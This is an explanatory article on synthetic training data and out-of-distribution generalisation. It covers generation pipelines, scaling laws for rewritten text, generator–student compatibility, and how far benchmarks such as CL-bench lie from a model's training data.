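# Does training on model-generated data improve out-of-distribution generalisation, and how should data-size curves be read?

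## What is synthetic training data, and what counts as out-of-distribution?

Synthetic training data is text, images or labels that one model produces and developers use to train another. The first model is called the generator, or teacher, and the second is called the student. For instance, a large language model might write ten thousand exam questions with worked answers, and a smaller model might train on them. Papers about such students often report that they also do well on tasks unlike those in their training data. Whether this is true depends a good deal on what "unlike" means, which depends on how the data was produced.

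The practice took its present form in late 2022. In *Self-Instruct*, Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) used 175 handwritten tasks to prompt GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, for more, then trained GPT-3 on the resulting 52,000 or so instructions. At Microsoft, Gunasekar, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Textbooks Are All You Need*, had GPT-3.5 write just under a billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of Python textbooks for a small coding model called phi-1. For its successor, phi-1.5, Microsoft researchers generated roughly 20 billion tokens of textbook-like text from 20,000 selected topics (*Textbooks Are All You Need II*, 2023).

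Microsoft's *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024) says it was "becoming increasingly common" for synthetic data to make up a large part of a training corpus. By 2026, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) call it a standard component in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*. The K2 Team (2026), in *K2-Horizon*, produced about 10 trillion synthetic tokens for a family of six open models, four of which share a corpus of 22 trillion tokens. *It's All Training* (2026) describes models trained only on synthetic text, almost 80 billion tokens generated from 58,698 Wikipedia articles and a few thousand other pages.

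The cost and scarcity of human data explain much of the use of synthetic data. *Human or Synthetic?* (2026) reports that a human annotation costs orders of magnitude more than a synthetic one. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a projection that developers will exhaust the stock of public human-written text around 2028.

### How a pipeline makes one example

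*When Does Generating More Help?* (Guo, Tong and colleagues, 2026) describes a synthesis pipeline as a triple (Q, T, p) of seed questions Q, a teacher T (the generator) and a protocol p. This description fits nearly every pipeline if Q can include any material the generator works from, such as documents, questions or images. Seed material can be rich, like Wikipedia articles, or very thin. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of TinyStories, a 2023 collection of children's stories that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote from constrained word lists and random combinations of topics and characters. The protocol covers everything else, including the prompt wording, sampling settings, filters and any rewriting. A dataset can therefore grow by adding seeds or generators (source expansion) or by generating more from the existing ones (fixed-source synthesis).

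This invented example uses steps from the pipeline in *Learning to Learn from Context* (AllSpark Team, 2026), which was built to teach a student model to reason over long documents. The seed document is a museum's handbook for lending objects to schools. Late returns cost 10 euros a day, up to a cap of 600 euros, but the cap does not apply to objects in category A.

The first step is to alter the handbook. The generator may have met the original during its own training and could answer from memory, so a model renames the museum and changes the daily fee to 15 euros. (In one check, the AllSpark Team found that a model could answer questions about a well-known technical standard perfectly without seeing it, and scored nearly zero once they had rewritten the standard.)

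The generator then receives a prompt such as "Write a question that a reader can answer only by combining two rules in this document, and list what a correct answer must contain." It returns the question "A school brings back a category B map 50 days late. What does it owe?" and a checklist containing the sum of 750 euros, the cap, and the final figure.

The generator then uses the handbook to answer its own question. Fifty days at 15 euros comes to 750 euros, but the cap applies to category B, so the school owes 600 euros.

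The AllSpark Team then filters the questions. The generator answers each one twice, once with the document and once without it, and a judge model marks both answers against the checklist. A question is kept only if the answer with the document meets at least 60% of the checklist, the answer without it meets at most 30%, and the two scores differ by at least 40 percentage points. The map question passes because the generator can only guess the fee without the handbook. "Why do museums charge for late returns?" would fail. In the real pipeline, 32.5% of questions failed on the first attempt.

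What remains is one training example: the handbook and the question as input, the worked answer as target output.

Other pipelines filter far less. Wang and colleagues used simple rules to remove duplicates and malformed items, and one of them inspected 200 of the results and found only 54% valid in every respect. The K2 Team deliberately left most of their synthetic text unchecked. They treat each token as a separate label for the text before it, so a wrong sum makes one label incorrect but leaves the labels around it usable.

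The museum pipeline writes new questions, as Self-Instruct did. Generators can also answer existing questions. Guo and colleagues took real mathematics and physics questions and sampled answers from a strong model until they had 32 correct ones for each question. Other generators rewrite existing documents. Niklaus and colleagues produced 486 billion tokens by turning web pages into tables, tutorials, lists of frequently asked questions and mathematical word problems. A generator can also label real inputs. Gunasekar and colleagues had GPT-4 grade about 100,000 real code files for their educational value. An image generator can draw a picture from a prompt such as "a photo of a heron", and the prompt then serves as the label. *A Survey on Evaluating Quality and Trustworthiness in LLM-Generated Data* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) also covers tables, graphs, computer logs and the action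 records of software agents.

### Pretraining, fine-tuning and the held-out test

Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so as to lower the training loss. The loss measures how badly the model predicts the training data. For a language model and a text of n tokens u₁ … uₙ it is usually

L = −(1/n) · Σ log P(uᵢ | the tokens before uᵢ)

If the student gives the correct next token after "the school owes" a probability of 0.25, that token adds −ln 0.25, about 1.39, to the sum. If further training raises the probability to 0.9, the token adds about 0.11.

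Pretraining starts from random parameters and lowers this loss over a corpus of trillions of tokens, which gives the model its general command of language and most of its knowledge. Supervised fine-tuning then continues training the model on a much smaller set of example inputs with target outputs. The AllSpark Team, for instance, used 9,625 examples. Often only the output counts towards the loss; Wang and colleagues gave the input a weight of zero. The museum student would read the handbook and the question, and the loss would cover only the worked answer.

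A student model can reach a low training loss by memorising, so developers also run a held-out test, which measures performance on examples kept out of training. Good performance on this test can't come from recalling the training examples alone, but it is much weaker evidence that the student can generalise far beyond them, since the held-out examples may resemble the training examples in every way that matters.

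### Out-of-distribution is a relation

A distribution, here, is a process that yields examples with certain frequencies. The museum pipeline is one such process and the museum's real inbox is another. Test data is out-of-distribution when it comes from a different process than the training data. The difference between the student's average loss on its training examples and its expected loss on a test then has two parts:

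test loss − training loss = (loss on fresh pipeline examples − training loss) + (test loss − loss on fresh pipeline examples)

Classical learning theory deals with the first bracket, which tends to shrink as the training set grows. The second bracket measures the distance between two processes, and generating more data from the same pipeline need not reduce it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the general condition that a model can generalise to a new distribution only if the environments it trained on are related in some way to the one where it is deployed.

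So a dataset is out-of-distribution only relative to the data a model was trained on. ImageNet-C, for example, consists of ImageNet photographs with added blur, noise, compression damage and similar distortions. It was out-of-distribution for models trained on clean ImageNet pictures. But Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) point out in *LAION-C* that image collections scraped from the web are full of blurred and badly compressed pictures, so the same test is fairly ordinary for a model trained on one of those. They built a replacement with six deliberately odd distortions. To check that it was less familiar, they used a standard measure of distance between sets of images, based on features that a neural network extracts from them. The new test was about 70 from the LAION web collection, compared with about 40 for ImageNet-C.

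It also matters how the training and test data differ. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022) classifies tests by, among other things, the kind of shift between training and test data and the source of that shift. Under a covariate shift, the inputs change but the correct answer to any given input stays the same. With synthetic data, the answers can change too. If the generator gets the cap rule wrong, the student learns answers that differ from the museum's.

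### Five tests for the museum student

One can rank tests by how much of the training data's construction process they share. In the table each step up removes something.

| Rung | A test item for the museum student | What it shares with the training data |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Random split of the same pool | Another generated question about the same handbook, with the map 60 days late | Seeds, generator and protocol |
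| 2. New seeds, same pipeline | The same generator's question about a theatre's costume-hire terms | Generator and protocol |
| 3. New generator | A different model's question about the costume-hire terms, from the same prompt and filter | Protocol |
| 4. Benchmark built by others | An expert's question about a long insurance policy, marked against the expert's own checklist | The general task, and perhaps the subject areas |
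| 5. Real use | A school secretary's email: the map is back, sorry, it was here over the holidays, what do we owe? | The task alone, and the email leaves out the dates |

Tests on the first two rungs are same-pipeline test sets, and those on the top two are outside test sets. A test from a new generator falls between them, because the prompt and the filter still determine what a question looks like.

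Some real tests fall between rungs. The AllSpark pipeline wrote up to three questions per document and kept 9,625 questions from 3,515 documents. If a random tenth of those questions had been held out as a test set, the great majority of test questions would have shared a document with at least one training question. Splitting by document instead would have moved the test up to the second rung without any extra data.

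The AllSpark Team tested on CL-bench. Human experts created all 1,899 of its tasks, according to *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026). That is the fourth rung, with a qualification. The team chose its source documents by following CL-bench's own list of subject categories and covered 16 of the 18. In a later reinforcement-learning stage, where the student earned a reward for good answers, the team also copied the judge's prompt word for word from the CL-bench evaluation. These choices didn't put CL-bench questions into the training data, but they did bring the data closer to the test than the phrase "a benchmark built by others" would suggest.

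Generators have usually been trained on much of the public web, including benchmarks. Van Duijn and colleagues warn that a generator can memorise benchmark questions and reproduce or closely paraphrase them when prompted for new training examples. If this happens, which the dataset's builders may not notice, even an expert-written test is in-distribution at best, because the model being tested has already trained on its questions or close paraphrases of them.

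Wang and colleagues give a rough idea of how much a model's score can rise when its training and test data share an origin. They tested GPT-3 on tasks it had not seen in training, taken from a human-written collection called Super-NaturalInstructions. It scored 39.9 on a measure of word overlap with the reference answers after training on instructions it had generated itself, and 49.5 after training on a similar number of examples from the collection's own training portion. They attribute the difference to the similar style and formatting of the collection's training and test instructions. The human-written data may also have been better in other ways, so style may not explain the whole gap.

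This raises two questions. The first is whether students trained on generated data improve on the upper rungs, and by more than their scores on the lower rungs would predict (researchers call this excess "effective robustness"). The second is how to read the data-size curve, the plot of test performance against the number of training examples that often accompanies a claim of generalisation. The AllSpark Team drew one from nested subsets of 100, 300, 1,000, 3,000 and 9,625 examples, where each larger set contains the smaller ones. What such a curve adds depends first on which test is used to measure performance. If the museum student were tested only on new questions from its own pipeline, its curve could rise at every step while it got no better at answering the school secretary.

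## Can a student learn more than its generator knew?

A generator makes no observations of the world. When the museum pipeline turned a lending handbook into a question and a worked answer, everything in the example came from the handbook or the generator's parameters. Similarly, a general result in information theory is that a fixed transformation of some data can't contain more information than the data did. Taken at face value, this means a student that had already read the handbook would gain nothing from the worked answer.

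But the result applies to a learner with unlimited computing power. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that computation can create useful information for a learner with limited compute. With unlimited compute, a learner can immediately work out from the handbook that a category B map 50 days late costs 600 euros. A small neural network trained on the handbook for a few passes may not be able to, so training on the worked answer can improve it. Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, mention AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. A fairly short program generates all its training games, yet the trained network is vastly larger than that program because it stores the results of a lot of computation.

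A gain can arise in several ways. The generator may pass on knowledge from its own, larger training data (knowledge transfer). It may put content the student already has into a form that is easier to learn from, for example by turning a dense paragraph of the handbook into a table of fees. It may write out consequences that the original left implicit, such as the 600 euros. Or training on the generated text may only bring out an ability the student already had.

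All four could be at work at once in an ordinary pipeline, but they have different implications. If knowledge transfer explained everything, generators that knew more would make better data, and a generator trained only on the student's own data would be useless.

### The rewriting scaling law

In *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) measured how much rewriting helps a student after accounting for the compute the rewriting uses. They trained students from scratch on mixtures of FineWeb-Edu, a collection of web pages filtered for educational value, and rewrites that Niklaus and colleagues had made from such pages using SmolLM2-1.7B, an open model with 1.7 billion parameters.

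The results are in bits per byte, where lower is better. Each token's penalty is computed from the probability the model gave the correct token, as in the training loss but with base-2 logarithms. The score is the sum of these penalties divided by the length of the text in bytes. For example, if the student gives the token " 600" a probability of 0.25, the penalty is 2 bits, and the token is four bytes long with its space, so the score is 0.5 bits per byte. Guessing every byte at random would score 8. Dividing by bytes makes it possible to compare models that split text into tokens differently. The main test was Paloma, a benchmark that gives equal weight to 16 sources of text, from Wikipedia to program code to the message board 4chan. It measures how well a model predicts text, which is related to answering questions correctly but isn't the same thing.

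The law predicts the student's loss from four quantities:

L(N, D, R, T) = A/N^α + B/D^β + E(R) + F(R, D, T)

N is the number of parameters in the student, D the number of training tokens, R the share of those tokens that are rewrites, and T the number of distinct natural tokens available. The other letters on the right-hand side are constants or functions that the researchers fitted to their runs.

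The terms A/N^α and B/D^β come from Chinchilla, an older scaling law for natural text. With the fitted exponents of about 0.20 for α and 0.24 for β, doubling the number of parameters N shrinks the first term by roughly 13%, and doubling the dataset size D shrinks the second by roughly 15%.

E(R) is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited data:

E(R) = E₀ − λₙ ln(1 − (1 − ρₙ)R) − λₛ ln(ρₛ + (1 − ρₛ)R)

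Roberts and colleagues divide the test text into a part of size λₙ, which natural web pages cover better, and a part of size λₛ, which the rewrites cover better. ρₙ measures how thinly the rewrites cover the first part, and ρₛ measures how thinly natural text covers the second. As R rises, the first logarithm adds a penalty for the missing natural text, and the second gives a benefit for the rewrites that replace it. With the fitted constants, E is about 0.806 with no rewrites, 0.723 when a third of the tokens are rewrites, and 0.790 when all of them are. The term corresponds to the distance between the training process and the test process.

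F(R, D, T) is a penalty for repetition:

F = P(1 − R)^s · ((1 − R)D/T − 1)₊

The fraction (1 − R)D/T is the number of times the student passes over the natural text. The small plus sign means that a negative value counts as zero, so the first pass adds no penalty. Suppose there are 5 billion natural tokens and the student trains on 20 billion. Without rewrites, it makes four passes, and the penalty is about 0.052 bits per byte with the constants for a 3-billion-parameter student. If half the training tokens are rewrites, it makes two passes and the penalty drops to about 0.004.

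In the law, rewrites change the floor and the repetition penalty but not how fast loss falls with N and D. If that is right, the best split of compute between model size and training tokens should be the same at every R. Roberts and colleagues found that it varies a little, but ignoring the variation raised the loss by at most 0.0015 bits per byte.

### Paying for the rewrites

Rewriting uses compute that could have gone into training. Compute is usually counted in FLOPs, single arithmetic operations. Training costs about 6N FLOPs per token. The rewriter, with Nᵣ parameters, spends about 2Nᵣ to read each source token and 2Nᵣ to write each new one. The total bill is therefore

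C = 6ND + 4NᵣRD

This accounting leaves out the resources used to train the rewriter. But it counts all the resources used to produce the rewrites against each student, although in practice many students can share the same rewrites.

The best share of rewrites grows with the budget because the compute used for rewriting counts against that budget and shrinks relative to training compute as the student gets larger. At 10¹⁹ FLOPs the best student has about 550 million parameters, so rewriting a token with a 1.7-billion-parameter model takes about twice as much compute as training on it. At 10²² FLOPs the best student has 22 billion parameters, and rewriting adds only about 5% to the compute per token. On the Paloma average, the estimated best share rises from under 10% at 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs to 32% at 10²².

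Roberts and colleagues then tested the forecast. They fitted the law to runs of up to 3 × 10²⁰ FLOPs and used it to choose the size, data and rewrite share (32%) of a run 33 times larger. The measured loss was 1.1% below the prediction. They also trained students of the same size with rewrite shares of 0%, 50% and 100%, and the 32% run was the best of the four.

This is a good forecast for Paloma, the benchmark used to tune the training settings, but it was weaker elsewhere. For runs designed around question answering, mathematics and code, the loss was 4%, 14% and 32% above the forecast, respectively. Rewrites helped less with DCLM, another natural corpus.

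### Did the student overtake its rewriter?

The 22-billion-parameter student trained on about 74 billion tokens, while SmolLM2-1.7B had trained on 11 trillion and used roughly ten times as much compute. Even so, the student had a lower loss than its rewriter on 10 of the 16 sources. On the average of all 16 it remained slightly behind, at 0.983 bits per byte against 0.972. Here are some of the sources:

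| Test source | Student, natural text only | Student, 32% rewrites | Rewriter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.726 | 0.716 | 0.758 |
| Web pages (C4, English) | 0.827 | 0.828 | 0.844 |
| Scientific papers (S2ORC) | 0.766 | 0.760 | 0.764 |
| Posts on the social network Gab | 1.719 | 1.579 | 1.587 |
| RedPajama, a mixed training corpus | 0.946 | 0.775 | 0.737 |
| Code in 100 programming languages | 1.106 | 0.694 | 0.511 |
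| Average of all 16 | 1.061 | 0.983 | 0.972 |

The student trained with rewrites beat the rewriter on ten of 16 sources, but the rewrites added only four of those wins, by margins of 0.002 to 0.008 bits per byte. The student trained on natural text alone also won on the other six, presumably because it was 13 times larger than the rewriter.

The rewrites did lower the student's average loss by 0.078, or about 7%. A third of that reduction came from program code, and the change on Wikipedia and ordinary web pages was 0.01 or less. The gain on code looks like knowledge transfer, because SmolLM2-1.7B had trained on large code collections and FineWeb-Edu contains little code. For the separate mathematics and code tests, the best share of rewrites rose to 100%.

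Some evidence fits that explanation poorly, though. The rewrites are full of lists, tables and headers, but less than 1% of their lines are code, so part of the gain on code may have come from training on text with a rigid layout. Across the 16 sources, the best share of rewrites was not associated with how strong the rewriter was on that source (a rank correlation of 0.03). It tended to be higher where the student trained on natural text was weak, although 16 sources provide only thin evidence for either result. Roberts and colleagues also cite earlier experiments by Pratyush Maini and others in which a 1.8-billion-parameter rewriter gave most of the benefit of a 7-billion-parameter one, and a rewriter's benchmark scores poorly predicted how useful its rewrites were.

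### A rewriter that has read nothing else

If the rewriter was trained on outside data, knowledge transfer could explain the student's improvement. The second experiment by Roberts and colleagues almost completely rules this out. They fixed a set of 5 billion natural tokens. For each student, they trained a rewriter of the same size on one pass over that set, then had it rewrite the same documents repeatedly. All the rewriter's information about the world therefore came from text that was also available to the student.

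The rewriters did get a little outside information. A freshly pretrained model doesn't follow instructions, so each rewriter was fine-tuned on 7 million tokens of rewrites by GLM-5.2, a much stronger model from Zhipu AI. These rewrites covered only 1,000 documents from the same 5-billion-token set and amounted to about 0.14% of its size, which is enough to teach a format and a style but few facts. The resulting rewriters weren't very good. When judge models compared their output with SmolLM2-1.7B's, none of them won more than 39% of the time.

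The rewrites still helped. The relevant baseline is a student trained for the whole budget on repeated passes over the natural text. The students also beat their rewriters, but that isn't surprising because the rewriters had trained on the text only once. With a budget equivalent to 24 passes, the 3-billion-parameter student trained only on natural text overfitted badly and ended at 1.512 bits per byte. Its best checkpoint, saved before the overfitting set in, was at 1.241, while the best mixture, with 71% rewrites, reached about 1.165. The best mixture beat the best natural-only run at all four student sizes, from 550 million to 3 billion parameters.

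A gain is therefore possible without new knowledge, but it is less clear what produced this one. Rewrites restate the text and may spell out some of its consequences, but they also reduce repetition, and the varied wording may simply keep a student from memorising. In the fitted law for the 1-billion-parameter student, the best rewrite share grows entirely because rewrites avoid repetition, and the mixture has no lower floor than natural text, whereas for the other three sizes it does.

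The question-answering results fit the idea that rewriting adds no new facts. The smallest student did best without rewrites at every budget but one, and the largest did best without them until the budget passed six readings of the text. On mathematics and code, mixtures of rewrites and natural text did best at every budget. A student trained only on rewrites also did worse than the best checkpoint of the student trained only on natural text (1.264 against 1.241).

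### Writing out what the data implies

Models fine-tuned on a fact often fail to learn its obvious consequences. In a well-known example, a model trained on "B's mother is A" can't say who A's son is, but it can answer if the statement is in its prompt. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) used this difference in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*. They put the training set in a language model's prompt, had the model reason over it, and added its inferences to the training set.

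They used a local prompt to generate rephrasings and reversals of a single sentence. They used a global prompt, with the entire training set in the context, to generate inferences linking one chosen document to the others. In the museum's case, the local prompt might turn "category A is exempt from the cap" into "the only category without a cap is A". With the global prompt, the model might combine a list of objects with the fee rules to infer which schools could face unlimited charges.

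The facts in these experiments were invented, which again rules out knowledge transfer, at least of facts. One dataset described fictional celebrities. Another described 110 categories of animals and objects, with realistic relations between them but nonsense words in place of all nouns, adjectives and verbs. For example, a training sentence might be "Gruds are a type of abme." On the simpler datasets, the model scored near chance before training.

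The main model was Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. On the celebrities, plain fine-tuning gave almost zero accuracy on reversed facts, because the model kept choosing names it had seen as answers in training. The model was nearly perfect with the whole dataset in its prompt, and fine-tuning on the enlarged dataset came close to that with nothing extra in the prompt at test time. On the nonsense categories, fine-tuning on the enlarged dataset also improved accuracy on reversals and simple deductions, and in many cases the fine-tuned model did better than the model with the documents in its prompt.

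Whether this result shows out-of-distribution generalisation depends on which training set the test is compared with. The local prompt included examples of reversals, and reversals were among the tests, so the enlarged training set probably contained many of the tested facts in nearly the form used in the test. The student did well on a test that was out of distribution relative to the original documents, but it may hardly have needed to generalise from its own training data, because the generator had already done the generalising. The improvement is still useful to anyone who has the original documents and wants a better model.

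The method also depends on what the generator can infer. The hardest test covered categories for which the training set gave only the parent category, so everything else had to be inferred from that. These questions stayed very difficult, and putting the documents in the prompt barely helped either, so the generator probably had few correct inferences to write down.

### Bringing out what the student already had

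In *Not All Synthetic Data Is Yours to Learn From*, Alemohammad, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a pipeline with almost nothing to transfer to the student. They gave a pretrained model only the marker that opens a text and let it continue, with no prompt, seed documents, filter or judge. They then fine-tuned a student on about 5 million tokens of this output at a very low learning rate.

When Qwen2.5-0.5B trained on its own output, it improved on school mathematics, science questions and code. A matched amount of human text didn't produce these gains. Some of them were short-lived: on GSM8K, a school mathematics benchmark, the best-performing text gave a sharp early gain that faded with more training. LLaMA-3.2-1B gained little from the same procedure. It improved modestly on multiple-choice comprehension, where human text was often just as good, but it didn't improve on mathematics and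 got substantially worse at code.

They then kept Qwen2.5-0.5B as the student and changed the generator. The student did best when trained on its own text. Text from Qwen2.5-7B, a larger model from the same series, came next, followed by text from Qwen3-8B, which is stronger still but was trained differently. Text from LLaMA-3.2-1B was the least useful and often did harm. To check whether Qwen models simply write better training text, they also tested a LLaMA student. It did no better on Qwen's text than on its own, and on some tests it did worse.

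Alemohammad and colleagues conclude that a dataset's usefulness depends on the pairing of generator and student, which they call compatibility. They ruled out some simpler explanations. Samples that resembled GSM8K problems were no more useful for GSM8K than samples that didn't. The probability the student assigned to the text didn't explain the ranking either. Text from Qwen and LLaMA had almost the same average loss under the Qwen student (9.10 and 9.01 per token) but opposite effects.

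Those loss values are also very high, meaning that the student finds most of the text very improbable. Such text is unlikely to have taught it much about mathematics, which is decent evidence that the training brought out abilities the student already had. Another test supports the same conclusion. It repeated the self-training on Pythia models, whose pretraining data is public, and tried to extract passages of that data from them. For the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the number of recoverable passages fell from about 540 to 34, while its score on a science benchmark rose by about 2.5 points. If the gains had come from rehearsing memorised text, the model should have recited more of it.

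"Compatibility" describes the pattern more than it explains it. The researchers suggest that text from a related model pushes the student's parameters in more useful directions, but they didn't measure those directions, and they tested only a few small models. The ranking also doesn't show that strong generators are a bad choice in ordinary pipelines, where a stronger model writes worked answers that are then filtered. The experiment used only 5 million tokens of unprompted text, which conveys knowledge poorly. The result doesn't mean that a model can keep training on its own output indefinitely, since repeated rounds can degrade it, an effect called model collapse.

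### Training the generator too

In all of these experiments the generator stayed fixed while the student learned. Su, Potapczynski and colleagues (2026), in *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, train the two together so that the generator learns to write data the student can use. They do this with epiplexity, a measure proposed by Finzi and colleagues. A dataset can be described by a program that predicts it and a list of corrections where the program is wrong. Epiplexity is the length of the program that makes this whole description shortest, among programs that run within a given compute budget. Repetitive text needs only a tiny program, and no program helps with random noise, so both score low. Text with a lot of learnable structure scores high.

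Nobody can compute this exactly for a neural network, so Su and colleagues estimate it as the area between the loss during training and the final loss. Their generator and student both started as copies of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. The generator wrote a batch, the student trained on it, and the generator's reward was how much the student's loss then fell on all the data generated so far. A reward based on the latest batch alone drove the generator towards producing near-noise.

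They then fine-tuned the student on seven tasks from GLUE, a standard set of language-understanding tests built by others. The average score was 73.9 for plain GPT-2, 76.0 after training on text from a frozen generator, and 76.7 with the trained generator. The researchers call the differences between the generators small compared with the variation between random seeds. The gain over plain GPT-2 is also uncertain, because most of it comes from one task, judging whether sentences are grammatical, where plain GPT-2's score had a standard deviation of 9.5 points over three runs. On the other six tasks, the trained generator's student beat plain GPT-2 by an average of 0.6 points.

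Meanwhile the student became worse at predicting real text. Its perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely next tokens it is choosing among, rose from 24.7 to 27.4 on web text like GPT-2's own training data, and also rose on two other web corpora. When both models started from random parameters, the procedure left the GLUE average essentially unchanged. This looks like the same kind of effect that Alemohammad and colleagues found, where whatever the student gains was already in its pretrained parameters. The gain could also come from further training on almost any text, since the same number of real tokens did about as well.

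### Starting from nothing

Cowsik and colleagues, at Tel Aviv University, Stanford and elsewhere, did get some benefit from random parameters. Their generator writes short programs in a minimal programming language that can, in principle, express any computation. Each program prints a string of bytes, and the learner trains to predict the next byte. The training data contains no human text, pictures or sound.

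The reward was difficult to design, because a generator that earns points whenever the learner finds a sequence hard can print random bytes. So the researchers compare the change that a new sequence would make to the learner's parameters with the direction those parameters have moved over the second half of training so far. A sequence the learner has mastered would barely change the parameters, and random bytes would push them in directions unrelated to what it has been learning, so both earn little. The generator earns the most from sequences that extend what the learner has recently learned. By round 512, the generator had found programs that print the Fibonacci numbers. The researchers found no such program among 164 million drawn at random.

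The learner's loss on English web text, images, speech, music, computer code and DNA fell steadily as compute increased, along a power law with exponents in the same range as, or a little higher than, published ones for training on real data (DNA was an exception). The processes that produced the training and test data differed more here than in any of the museum student's tests. Training on programs drawn at random from the same language gave much slower progress, so the choice of programs mattered. A third kind of training data, artificial grammars that resemble the nested structure of sentences, worked better than the learned programs on text and code but worse on images and sound.

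To explain this, Cowsik and colleagues divide the data term of the older scaling law in two:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D_c^β + C/D_u^γ

D_c is the amount of contingent information, meaning facts that could have been otherwise, such as the museum's fee of 15 euros. D_u is the amount of universal structure, meaning patterns such as copying, nesting and counting that turn up in many kinds of data. Computation can increase D_u. In the researchers' experiment, D_c stays at zero, so the lowest loss the model can reach is higher than for a model trained on real-world data. In Xinhua's *Study finds AI can learn without real-world data* (2026), the researchers stress that the method can't teach a model facts about the real world.

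The division is a hypothesis that fits the curves, and the experiments are small, with models under 25 million parameters. The researchers also used the loss on real web text and DNA to choose their training settings. They disclose this and call the leakage limited because no real data changed the parameters directly. The method has some practical value as a head start. A model that started from these parameters converged after 421 million tokens of real image data, compared with 588 million for one that started from random parameters, but most of the difference in loss had disappeared by the end of training.

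Carstens-Behrens (2026), in *Learning to Learn a Language*, reports a similar result for a model trained only on artificial sequences that aren't language. With its parameters frozen, the model gets better at predicting real Wikipedia text as it reads. In six languages, its loss falls from 8 bits per byte, the loss from random guessing, to between 0.9 and 2.4 after a million bytes. The synthetic training taught the model how to learn a language, and it learned each language from the Wikipedia text.

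## Do language models trained on generated text do better on outside tests?

A student model can gain from generated data even when the generator was trained on no extra data, but most of the evidence comes from tests of how well small models predict text. Most users care more about whether a model solves tasks, including tasks that the data's makers didn't write. *Learning to Learn from Context*, the source of the museum pipeline, is the most ambitious recent attempt to show a gain on such tasks.

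The AllSpark Team fine-tuned Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model with 35 billion parameters, on the 9,625 examples from that pipeline, each built on a rewritten public document. They then tested it on CL-bench, the expert-written benchmark of long-document tasks. A task counts as solved only if a judge model finds that the answer meets every item on the task's checklist. None of the much larger models the team tested reached 28%.

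Before fine-tuning, the student solved 13.7% of the 1,899 tasks. Afterwards it solved 22.8%, or about 170 more tasks. Reinforcement learning with a reward for each checklist item met then raised the score to 24.6%, slightly above the 23.9% scored by Qwen3.8-2.4T, the 2.4-trillion-parameter model that generated the training answers.

The team also ran more than 20 other benchmarks, and trained a second student on the same questions with answers from a different teacher, GLM-5.2. Here are some of the scores, before any reinforcement learning:

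| Test | What it measures | Before fine-tuning | Answers by Qwen3.8-2.4T | Answers by GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CL-bench | Using a long document | 13.7 | 22.8 | 19.8 |
| CL-bench Life | The same, in everyday situations | 8.4 | 12.6 | 10.4 |
| AALCR | Reasoning over long texts | 62.6 | 68.0 | 63.9 |
| IFBench | Obeying precise instructions | 57.7 | 71.7 | 55.7 |
| ARC-AGI-1 | Abstract grid puzzles | 47.4 | 63.8 | 63.4 |
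| LiveCodeBench | Programming problems | 85.7 | 86.2 | 90.3 |
| OJBench | Competition programming | 41.4 | 40.5 | 46.1 |
| SimpleQA | Recalling short facts | 20.9 | 18.7 | 19.7 |

When trained on answers by Qwen3.8-2.4T, the student gained 14.0 points on IFBench and 16.4 on ARC-AGI-1, though neither tests reading long documents. Its coding scores barely changed, and it lost 2.2 points on SimpleQA. These results are consistent with data that teach a model to use a document but contain few facts worth remembering, because the pipeline deliberately changed the names and numbers.

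When trained on GLM-5.2's answers (last column), the student showed no gain on IFBench and scored 5 to 10 points lower on four other tests of instruction following, but it improved at code. So the spill-over to instruction following seems to come from how Qwen3.8-2.4T answers questions, not from practice with documents as such.

The gain on ARC-AGI-1 was nearly the same with both teachers, but its source is unclear. Every training answer included the teacher's reasoning trace, the text a model writes before its final answer, and imitating a strong model's reasoning might help with puzzles whatever that reasoning is about. A control student trained on the same teachers' answers to ordinary questions would show how much the documents contributed. The reinforcement-learning stage raised the CL-bench score but lowered the ARC-AGI-1 score back to 51.8.

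### How far outside the training data was the test?

The AllSpark Team conclude that their approach improves context learning "beyond the training distribution". Their CL-bench results are weaker evidence for this than results on an expert-written benchmark would normally be, because the team chose their documents to match CL-bench's subject categories. They left out two categories, Workflow Orchestration and Operational Procedures, which consist mostly of records of agents at work. Such records are hard to find among public documents. Only these two categories are out of distribution by subject, so a separate score on them would test the claim better than the overall average does.

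The student that scored 22.8% is also the best of three, one for each teacher, and the team compared the three on CL-bench itself. This probably inflates the score a little, but it doesn't account for the whole gain, because the other two students still scored 19.7% and 19.8%.

CL-bench is therefore near the bottom of the fourth rung, which covers benchmarks built by others. CL-bench Life, which tests models on real-life contexts, is probably further from the training data. The student's score rose by half on CL-bench Life and by two-thirds on CL-bench. IFBench and ARC-AGI-1 fit the fourth rung more clearly, since nothing in the pipeline imitates them. None of the tests measures real use, the fifth rung.

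The team sorted CL-bench's 500 contexts, roughly and by their own judgement, into public documents and fictional ones. The student's score rose from 17.5% to 31.1% on tasks with fictional contexts, but only from 9.0% to 12.2% on tasks with public documents. About 145 of the 170 extra tasks it solved therefore had fictional contexts, although the training data came from public documents. The team interpret this as further evidence that the student learned a general way of reasoning that transfers to invented material.

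Alternatively, the fictional tasks may be closer to the training data than the public ones in one respect. A public document with its names and numbers changed is already partly fictional, and the student's training rewarded it for relying on the document rather than its memory. The fictional tasks require the same habit, while on the public tasks the student's memory of the subject can interfere. The public tasks may also be harder, as the team acknowledge, since the untrained student did much worse on them too.

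### Rewritten text in pretraining

Fine-tuning experiments like this one start from a model trained on much of the web, so it's hard to tell what the new data added. Pretraining experiments avoid this problem because the researchers choose all of the student's training data.

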